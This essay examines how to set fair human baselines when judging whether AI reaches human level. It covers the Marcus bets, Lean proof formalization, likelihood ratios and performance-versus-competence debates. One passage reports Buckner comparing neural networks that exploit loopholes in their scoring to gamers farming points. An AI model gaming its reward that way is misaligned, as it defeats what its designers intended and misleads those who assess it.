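# Fair human baselines for AI on tasks that people do badly, such as formalizing proofs and drawing precise pictures

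## Where did the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. No agreed test for it exists, so researchers and their critics propose tasks and then argue over what a pass or a failure would mean. Most people can do many of these tasks, such as following the plot of a film. But hardly anyone can rewrite a published mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step, and few people can produce a picture that matches a detailed description exactly. Since most people would fail at tasks like these, it isn't obvious that a machine's failure is evidence that it hasn't reached human level.

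In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, put both kinds of task on one list. Elon Musk had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. He took AGI to mean a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as the human kind, and he named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He arranged them from the easiest for most people to those that demand the most expertise:

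1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, who the characters are and what drives them
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including ones that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a program can verify

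Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) credits Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, as a co-author of the list. Vivek Wadhwa, a writer on technology, matched the stake, and others joined in. The pool reached $500,000 within days, but Musk didn't answer.

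Under the three-of-five rule, it hardly mattered that few people can convert a proof, because a system that could do the film, novel and kitchen tasks would have won the bet for Musk without doing any mathematics.

### The bet of December 2024

Two and a half years later, Marcus found someone who would bet against him. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expects fast progress. Their post, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and they warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

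A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. The judges may accept some tailoring of a system to a task but not ten completely separate systems. They are also supposed to consider what is feasible with modest resources, which the bettors put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

Four of the five items from 2022 came back. The kitchen went, because the bettors didn't want the result to hang on robotics. They described the ten tasks as four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need expert ability, and four at the limits of the most proficient people. They didn't say which task belongs where, but the list seems to run in that order:

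- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, plot twists and jokes included; do much the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; pick up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form (in a footnote the bettors narrowed this to twenty papers, all of which must come out right).

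Brundage needs eight tasks to win and the first two groups contain only six, so he also needs at least two of the last four. He would lose the bet even if an AI matched ordinary adults and experts on every task in their groups.

In the comments on the post by Marcus and Brundage, one reader, who expects AI to be much smarter than the average person by 2027, objected that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A machine that did so, the reader argued, would be showing substantially more than AGI. Another took the bet to be about a machine better than 99% of humans. A third raised the figure to 99.99999%, which would leave about 800 people on Earth unsurpassed. These readers mentioned the books, screenplays and discoveries but not the proof task. Their objection applies to that task too, since most people have never seen the software it requires.

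Part of the explanation is that the list mixes two standards. The bettors drew it from two earlier essays by Marcus, one with criteria for AGI and one with criteria for intelligence on a par with leading humans. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. That seems right despite the readers' objection, because a machine that does more than most people can is still good evidence. The objection does apply to the opposite inference, from a low score to the absence of AGI. Marcus made that inference in 2022, when he wrote that with only one or two of the five tasks achieved, nobody could claim to have achieved the general part. He doesn't treat success as conclusive either. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that even impressive results on individual tasks are not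 sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

In September 2026, gleem guessed in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, that most people would find even the first four tasks, the easier ones on the list, harder than Marcus expects. gleem also asked how much education the ordinary adult is supposed to have had. The bettors' amendment to the obituary task lends this some support, because it calls for the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*, which professionals write. A commenter on the bet described a holiday argument about how much of a Nazi sympathizer the audience is meant to think one film character is. Several people in the room had seen the film more than five or six times and still couldn't say. One of the bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. That standard is sensible, but it takes a thoughtful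 viewer to meet it, and plenty of ordinary adults would not.

The bet runs until the end of 2027. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is weak evidence of how the judges would rule, because Marcus is one of the two parties to the bet, made the remark in passing, and complained in the same post that sceptics had been given no early look at the model. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, records his earlier and more cautious prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

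Outside forecasters also favoured Marcus at the start. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the bet's Metaculus page, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave him an 83% chance. Yet the site's forecast that AI would be able to formalize arbitrary published proofs before 2030 stood at 90%, not far below the 99% for answering questions about a novel, even though far fewer people can do the first than the second.

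### Baselines, proof assistants and compositional prompts

Neither of Marcus's lists came with a measurement of how well people do the tasks. The bettors sorted the tasks by judgement. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, under stated conditions, with which researchers can compare a machine. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, measured people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants were paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and that they attempted about nine games per session. With less time, no bonus, or different participants, the human score might well have been different.

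For the same reason, "human-level" is incomplete without a comparison group. It means at least as good as the people in that group, so a program that writes legal briefs could be human-level compared with adults in general but far worse than trial lawyers.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. For example, most people would accept as obvious that two even numbers add up to an even number. To prove it in Lean, somebody first has to define "even" (a number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k) and state the claim in those terms. They then write the steps: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier steps or results already in a library. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*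 (Singal, 2026) explains the use of Mathlib, Lean's main library, with a joke: once somebody has proved that all dogs are blue, you can state the colour of the next dog without looking at it.

Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does it. The definitions and the claim together make up the formal statement. The statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the original, which a checker can't verify. If the writer mistakenly defines "even" as n = 3k, the same steps work with 3 in place of 2, and Lean accepts the proof. The proof is valid, but it is about multiples of three instead of even numbers.

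On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, instead of writing a traditional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, likely more than all the Lean code humans had written before, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checkers by the next day. Singal notes that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the result. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. It would also fail if the formal statement did not match the Riemann Hypothesis, though the hypothesis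 is short enough for many mathematicians to compare the two.

The bet calls for a different task, converting proofs that already exist in ordinary language. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing, but it did not change his mind about AGI. He argued that current AI could not have produced it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months.

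For pictures, the equivalent of a formal statement is a compositional prompt, which specifies which object has which property and how the objects are related. An example is "a red cube on top of a blue sphere, with a green cone to the left of both". A picture of a blue cube on a red sphere is wrong because the colours are swapped, even if it is well drawn. A crude crayon sketch is right if it matches the description. A separate bet in 2022 was about prompts like this.

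### Four ways of doing a task badly

"People do this badly" can mean at least four things, and the debate over the bet tends to blur them.

A low success rate on a task may mean that few people have learned it. Most adults couldn't write a usable legal brief, but many could after law school and some practice, so their low success rate reflects what they have studied more than what they are able to do.

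The task may also be slow or costly. Copying out Alpöge's proof by hand requires only literacy and patience, but a person who copied a thousand lines every day would need more than 46 years to finish.

Sometimes people can do the work at a reasonable pace and make errors. A professional programmer can certainly write 10,000 lines of code. Writing them without a single bug is another matter, although the bettors seem to have filed that under ordinary expert ability. (Arithmetic, on which Marcus has also remarked, is the classic case.)

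Finally, it may be that no one can do the task. People usually infer this from the fact that no one has done it, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Until November 2026, the Riemann Hypothesis looked like a clear example of a problem no one could solve, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than a century and a half. But according to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI assistance, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If it is correct, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI.

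The rest of the text relies on this distinction. Any competent lawyer drafting a brief is probably "better than 99% of humans", and so is somebody who makes a Nobel-calibre discovery, but in a quite different way. Marcus and Brundage group the proof task with the discovery. But someone who converts a published proof starts from an argument that somebody else has already found, and the main obstacles may be that few people have learned a language like Lean and that the work is slow.

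## What must a human-level machine do at a task people do badly?

Suppose a test has 100 proofs to formalize or 100 pictures to draw, and a specified group of people gets 30 right on average. Machine A gets 20 right, machine B gets 50, and machine C gets all 100. Which machines count as human-level depends on how the pass mark is set.

Under a relative standard, the pass mark depends on how well people do the task. Here the mark is 30, so B and C pass and A fails. Under an absolute standard, the pass mark depends only on the task. If the task is to get everything right, the mark is 100 however well people do, so A, B and the people all fall short.

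Both standards can use the same marking scheme. A formalized proof with an invalid step is wrong, however hard people find the task. The standards differ in how many right answers a machine needs.

Psychologists make a similar distinction. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) contrasts scales based on how a population performs with "criterion-referenced" scales, which describe what a person can do, such as how many two-digit numbers they can remember. The researchers point out that criterion-referenced scores from different fields have no common unit. Formalizing fifty proofs is hard to compare with drawing fifty pictures until we know how many people can do each.

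### Five definitions of human-level

The best-known definitions of human-level AI are mostly relative to human performance. They differ in which people the machine is compared with and how many tasks count, and both choices matter a lot when people do a task badly.

In his letter to Musk, Marcus defined AGI as requiring flexibility along with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who brought the term AGI into its current use, said he was happy with this definition. Comparable reliability is a relative standard, so if people get 30 items right, a machine that gets about 30 is reliable enough. But the definition doesn't say which people, and the tasks in the same letter are stricter. The code has to be bug-free and the proofs can be arbitrary ones, whether or not any person could manage that, so a machine could satisfy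 the definition and still fail the tasks.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. It compares machines with workers, and the people who formalize proofs as work are specialists, so the general public's low score doesn't lower the standard. If the 30 in the example is the specialists' score, B does well enough, but it must also cost less than they do. Because the definition covers every task, a machine that failed only at formalization would not qualify.

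The definition includes cost because the surveys concern effects on society. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, says that the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. That's a good reason to forecast when this might happen, but it's less clear why cost should matter in judging whether a machine is as capable as a person.

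Small changes in wording also have large effects on the forecasts. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. The survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and framing may contribute.

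The questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) sets a much lower bar for the same term, "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that bar without being able to formalize proofs, because it only has to manage most professions. "Typical human" is also ambiguous. It could mean a typical member of the profession, who may be very good at it, or a typical member of the public, who can't formalize a proof at all.

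*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) deals with this ambiguity with a scale that compares machines with skilled adults. A Competent machine does at least as well as 50% of them, an Expert machine at least as well as 90%, and an Exceptional machine at least as well as 99%. A Superhuman machine outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level at most cognitive tasks, but it can be worse at some.

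The scale's percentiles count only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill. A machine's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction is important for tasks people do badly. For formalization, it would leave only people who have learned to use a proof assistant.

Morris and colleagues don't seem to follow their own rule when rating image generators. They rated DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They gave it this rating even though it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. But most people aren't skilled at drawing. Professional illustrators seldom get the number of fingers wrong, and DALL-E 2 might well have rated lower in comparison with them.

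*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many designers of human intelligence tests use. It tests for skills that well-educated people frequently have, not for the combined skills of all such people. The mathematics tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Few well-educated adults have used a proof assistant, so a machine could apparently be unable to formalize any proof and still score 100%. The tests include making pictures, but the sample requests, such as a golden retriever playing in a park, are easy to satisfy.

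An ordinary graduate would probably not score 100%, though. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. One sample question is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which plenty of well-educated adults couldn't give. They also let anyone grade a machine by judging whether it can do the tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their Google DeepMind proposal would rank machines against a sample of adults. Although Hendrycks and colleagues word their definition as a relative standard, it is close to an absolute one in practice on the harder questions.

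### How headlines confuse the two standards

A newspaper could accurately report machine B's result as "AI beats people at proofs" or as "AI gets half of all proofs wrong". Somebody who reads only the first report may think that B has mastered the task, and somebody who reads only the second may think that B is worse than a person.

Real results can cause the same confusion. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. Romero and colleagues cite scores of about 70% for experts in the field and 85–88% for leading models. The models had clearly passed by a relative standard, but they still got at least 12% of the questions wrong.

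They also cite an evaluation in which the best AI agents reached only 50–70% of human performance. This percentage is the ratio of the agents' score to the human score, not the share of tasks the agents got right. Machine A, with 20 right answers against a human score of 30, is at 67% of human performance.

Romero and colleagues say that headlines about AI contradict each other partly because of which tasks and people are chosen. For example, language models have outscored people on some academic tests but done worse than people on more realistic tasks. Two newspapers can also seem to contradict each other when they report the same test with the same people, if they confuse the standards.

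An average also doesn't show how many people B beat. If everyone in the group got about 30 items right, B beat them all. But the average would also be 30 if three people in ten got everything right and the rest got nothing right. B would then have beaten 70% of the group and lost badly to the rest. If the group consisted of skilled adults, B would rate as Superhuman at the task on the Levels of AGI scale in the first case, but only Competent in the second.

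### What low human scores excuse

The readers who objected to the bet between Marcus and Brundage pointed out that hardly anyone could do its hardest tasks. Under a relative standard, this is a good reason to lower the pass mark. B gets 50 items right and people get 30, so B passes comfortably, though it would fail if people got 90. It would be unfair to say that B's mistakes keep it from being human-level.

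The same argument doesn't excuse machine A, which missed a pass mark that is only 30 because people find the task hard. Making a further allowance for the difficulty would count it twice. A fell short of these people at this task, but how much we can infer from that about its wider abilities depends on how likely a human-level machine would be to get the same score.

A relative standard stops being informative when people score close to zero. If the comparison group is all adults, nearly everyone will formalize no proofs, and a machine that formalizes none will match them. The Levels of AGI scale avoids this by comparing machines only with people who have the skill, but that makes the standard much harder to meet.

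Another part of the same proposal is in some tension with this. Morris and colleagues say that finding "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform" is enough to show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level. Formalization isn't such a task if "people" means adults in general, but it could be if it means people who use Lean. Morris and colleagues also expect that a system won't need to pass every task, since each person's abilities are uneven too and we still consider people generally intelligent. On that view, failing at formalization would matter much less than it does under the AI Impacts definition.

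### Why success at a hard task doesn't show general ability

Success at something people find difficult also doesn't imply general ability. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than almost anyone, but Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, which they don't count as AI. They class Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Exceptional narrow AI, and the later chess program Stockfish as Superhuman narrow AI. Neither chess program can read a novel. A system built only to write Lean could likewise formalize every proof in the literature and still be unable to follow a film.

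*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of tasks, and treats general intelligence as the ability that covers all cognitive tasks. One task is a very small sample of that range, but it can still be informative about a person because people's abilities tend to go together. For example, we can be fairly confident that a chess grandmaster can read a newspaper. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes general intelligence in people as consistent adequacy across reasoning, memory, perception and other faculties, and notes that an extreme deficiency in one usually causes serious impairment.

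A machine can excel at some abilities and lack others entirely. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. They warn that a total can hide such a gap, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems in the 2025 study don't meet the well-educated-adult standard, since that standard requires parity across the full range of abilities.

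Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found a variety of AI systems' capabilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computing used in their initial training. If many abilities improve together, a general-purpose model's success at one difficult task is some evidence that it will do well at others. The evidence is much weaker for a program built only for that task.

### When matching people isn't enough

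The best argument for an absolute standard is that people sometimes have to rely on the machine. A calculator that made as many mistakes as its owner would be of little use. A mathematician who wants to build on a formalized proof needs it to be correct, even if most colleagues would have made the same error. Morris and colleagues make the related point that a language model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't reliably correct, doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to make it an AGI.

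One reply is that reliability in use measures how useful a machine is, not whether it matches people. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly separate intelligence from economic value. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues point out that tests of cognitive ability are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

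The reply seems right about parity, because under an absolute standard the people in the example, who got 30 right, wouldn't be human-level either. But an absolute standard still matters to anyone deciding whether to use B without supervision, because B can do much better than people and still be wrong half the time.

Even for practical purposes, a machine doesn't always have to be perfect. A self-driving car can be worth having if it's safer than the drivers it replaces. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing it with drivers who have modern safety aids, since they are the realistic alternative. It also matters whether users can spot the errors. Lean would reject B's invalid proofs, so a mathematician could keep the rest after checking that the formal statements matched the original ones. Without a checker, someone would have to check all 100 proofs by hand.

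Marcus and Brundage set an absolute standard for their proof task by requiring correct results on all twenty papers. That's reasonable for software that mathematicians are supposed to trust. A test of parity with people would also require knowing how many of the twenty a human specialist would get right, and the bettors gave no figure.

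## When is a failure evidence against human-level ability?

Suppose a machine tries to formalize a published proof and fails. The more likely a human-level machine would be to fail too, the weaker the evidence that this machine is below human level. If a human-level machine would almost certainly fail, we've learned almost nothing.

Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same observation. Here it is the probability of the failure if the machine lacks the claimed level, divided by the probability of the failure if the machine has it:

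likelihood ratio = P(failure, if the machine lacks the level) ÷ P(failure, if the machine has the level)

A ratio of 1 means the failure is no evidence either way. A ratio of 9 means a machine below human level is nine times as likely to fail this way as one at or above it, so we should multiply the odds that the machine is below human level by nine.

If 99% of ordinary adults failed a formalization task, a machine's failure on it would be very weak evidence against the claim that the machine matches an ordinary adult. The machine would have about a 99% chance of failing if the claim were true and at most a 100% chance if it were false, so failure is at most 100/99, or about 1.01, times as likely if the claim is false. Someone who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being false should raise that to at most about 50.3%. Setting more proofs wouldn't help much, because an adult who fails the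 first one because they have never seen Lean will fail the next hundred for the same reason.

Now consider the same failure as evidence about whether the machine matches an expert. Suppose trained experts fail the task 10% of the time and machines below expert level fail it 90% of the time. The failure then counts nine to one against the claim that the machine matches an expert, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it was below expert level should raise that to 90%.

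The second calculation assumes that an expert-level machine fails as often as experts do, and this could easily be wrong. A machine might match experts across mathematics as a whole but be worse at writing Lean. If such machines failed 45% of the time, the ratio would be only 2. The test could also make the machine fail more often, for example by not letting it look up definitions in Lean's library, as human experts routinely do.

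### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study babies and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that AI researchers should do as they do and separate what a creature knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". If the same person can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, they lack the knowledge.

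Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when psychologists showed them objects floating in mid-air, they stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along and that something else, perhaps poor control of their hands, hid this knowledge. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

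Firestone describes three ways to do something similar for machines, with examples from image recognition. The first is to give the machine human limitations. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a neural network label a cat as a dog, which seems to prove that its vision is nothing like ours. One team put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. The cats in the altered photographs looked doglike to people too, at least at a glance.

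The second way to make the comparison fair is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they have to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

The third is to fit the task to people and to networks separately. One experiment used small patches of pictures that the experimenters had selected by testing people. When the patches shrank past a critical size, people's accuracy at recognizing them collapsed, whereas networks' accuracy declined gradually. When another team selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

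Firestone took one gap between people and machines to be real. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, which people learn from six examples, the best network couldn't do significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone looked for an unfair obstacle and found none, since people and networks had the same two answers to choose from and even ducklings manage similar tasks.

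That conclusion was reasonable for those nine networks but didn't extend far beyond them. Firestone mentions in a footnote that another team had already found an inefficient solution. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue that visual reasoning might not require feedback mechanisms, although others had suggested it does.

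Formalization raises the same questions. A person who works in Lean gets an error message after each bad step, fixes it and tries again. A machine that has to write the whole proof in one go, without error messages, is doing a much harder task. Suppose that under those conditions an expert-level machine would fail 60% of the time and a weaker one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio then drops from 9 to about 1.6. A human expert would also do terribly under those conditions, and that wouldn't show that the expert couldn't formalize proofs.

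### The nested sentences

In the sentence "The dogs that the girl behind the fence feeds are old", one clause sits inside another. To get the verbs right, you have to remember that "girl" goes with "feeds" and "dogs" with "are". Many linguists consider such nesting a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four language models on nested sentences in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and its verb were close together, but fell below chance when three more words, such as "behind the fence", separated them. People did better than the models on these harder sentences, and the team concluded that the models fell short in processing structure.

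Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then compared how the people and the models had taken the test, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before they started, while the models had received the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt to stand in for the training, the models did as well as the people or better. They also handled sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

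*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Lampinen also re-examined the human results and found that people seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet the difficult structures, even after training. The earlier study's reasoning about the models, applied to those first attempts, would imply that people can't handle nested grammar either.

The examples may have taught the models a pattern instead of just showing them what the task was. But the training could have done the same for the people, so this possibility doesn't restore the original gap. Lampinen's result undermines the inference from the first set of failures to a missing ability, because those failures came from comparing people who had practised with models that hadn't. It doesn't show that models process grammar as people do.

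### Which excuses are good ones?

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Critics readily ask whether a language model that succeeds really has the ability, but they seldom ask whether a model that fails has the ability and failed for some other reason. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit "auxiliary oversight" and describe three such reasons.

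A model may fail because the test demands an extra skill. A small model may answer wrongly when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, but it often does better if you instead check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Asking the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly as well as be sensitive to it. A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can fail a mathematics problem on a small budget and solve it on a larger one. Finally, a model may fail because another process interferes, as in one experiment where a small network had learned a general method of addition but was still affected by answers it had memorized earlier.

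They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", a bias against successes in which people dismiss an ability because the machine's method isn't the human one. They argue that a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, whether or not people use the same procedure. A giant table of memorized sums is different because it wouldn't help with a new sum.

A determined defender could explain away any failure in this way. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand make performance worse and be independent of the ability in question. But people can disagree about whether a demand is independent, as they did over letter puzzles. A typical puzzle says that "abc" changes to "abd" and asks what the same change would do to "pqrs". One team reported that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, matched or beat people on several tests of this general kind. Martha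 Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried versions with a shuffled alphabet. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, people solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT models did substantially worse. The first team answered that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letters, which the models couldn't do reliably without running code.

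This may be a good defence of the claim that those models could reason by analogy, but it's a bad defence of the claim that they were human-level in general, because people can count along an alphabet. Blaming a failure on the lack of some other ability defends a claim about one ability but weakens a claim about all of them. Excuses about missing instructions or too little computing time don't have this problem.

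### Idealized people

A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated view of how well humans meet it. He takes the idea from animal research, where experimenters have tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and then attributed the difference in performance to the children's minds.

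One of Buckner's examples concerns the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, whereas its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. He thinks it would be fairer to count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples, rather than the one that common sense counts. At the ten to twelve images per second that he cites for human vision, ten minutes comes to 6,000 to 7,200 views. He gets the rest by including even briefer glimpses that the brain processes and memories that it replays during sleep. A count of one is surely wrong, but his estimate is very rough, since nobody knows how many training images a glimpse is worth.

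He responds similarly to the complaint that networks exploit loopholes in their scoring instead of doing what their designers wanted. People playing the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours straight building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earns a few points, and nobody infers from this that they lack real intelligence.

Measurements of people support the general charge. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine published AI tests, mostly about social situations, humour and morals. On average the people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have got 50%. If you assumed that people score 100% on these tests, a model with 70% would look far below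 human level, but it would be about average. (In some of these cases the official answer is probably at fault, since the questions are matters of judgement. That can't happen with an invalid step in a Lean proof, although it can happen when people judge whether a formal statement is faithful.)

Buckner's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. He sets aside as an open question whether networks can manage language, causal reasoning and combining familiar concepts in new ways. Marcus's film and novel tasks rely on all three. Showing that people share a weakness also isn't enough, because a machine could have it to a much greater degree.

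### When the kind of mistake matters

Two solvers with the same error rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose that an expert and a machine each fail to formalize 10 proofs out of 100. The expert ran out of time on the ten longest. The machine failed on all ten proofs that use mathematical induction, a standard method that proves a claim for the number 1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The number of failures is no evidence that the machine is below expert level, since the expert failed just as often, but the pattern can be. If one expert in a thousand would show this pattern, compared with one in ten machines below expert level, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favor of the machine being below expert level.

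Correct answers can hide a similar gap. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell and her colleagues gave a simpler version to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the puzzle's concept, and a solver with a rule like that could well fail the next puzzle.

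This is decent evidence of a difference, but the rule someone states isn't always the rule they used. Buckner describes experiments in which people choose between options, the experimenter secretly swaps their choice for another, and most people readily explain why they picked the option they had actually rejected. Models' explanations may be no more reliable.

We can also wrongly count a mistake against a machine just because it looks strange. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance from "human-like" performance, which includes making similar mistakes. They point out that copying human errors may be counterproductive in a field like theorem proving, where there are correct answers. I think we should judge a strange mistake by what it predicts. If it shows that the machine can't do induction, the machine will fail on the next induction proof and on a lot of other mathematics.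 But if the machine makes odd slips at random, no more often than an expert makes ordinary ones, we have little reason to expect worse mistakes later.

### The five-year-old and the peasants

GPT-3 failed simple questions about everyday situations, and Marcus took these mistakes as a sign that it had no internal model of the world and only matched patterns in text. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, put Marcus's GPT questions to "the local five-year-old". She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Alexander asked whether we should say that she had no model of the world either. He argued that five-year-olds reason less well than adults but aren't missing a part of the brain.

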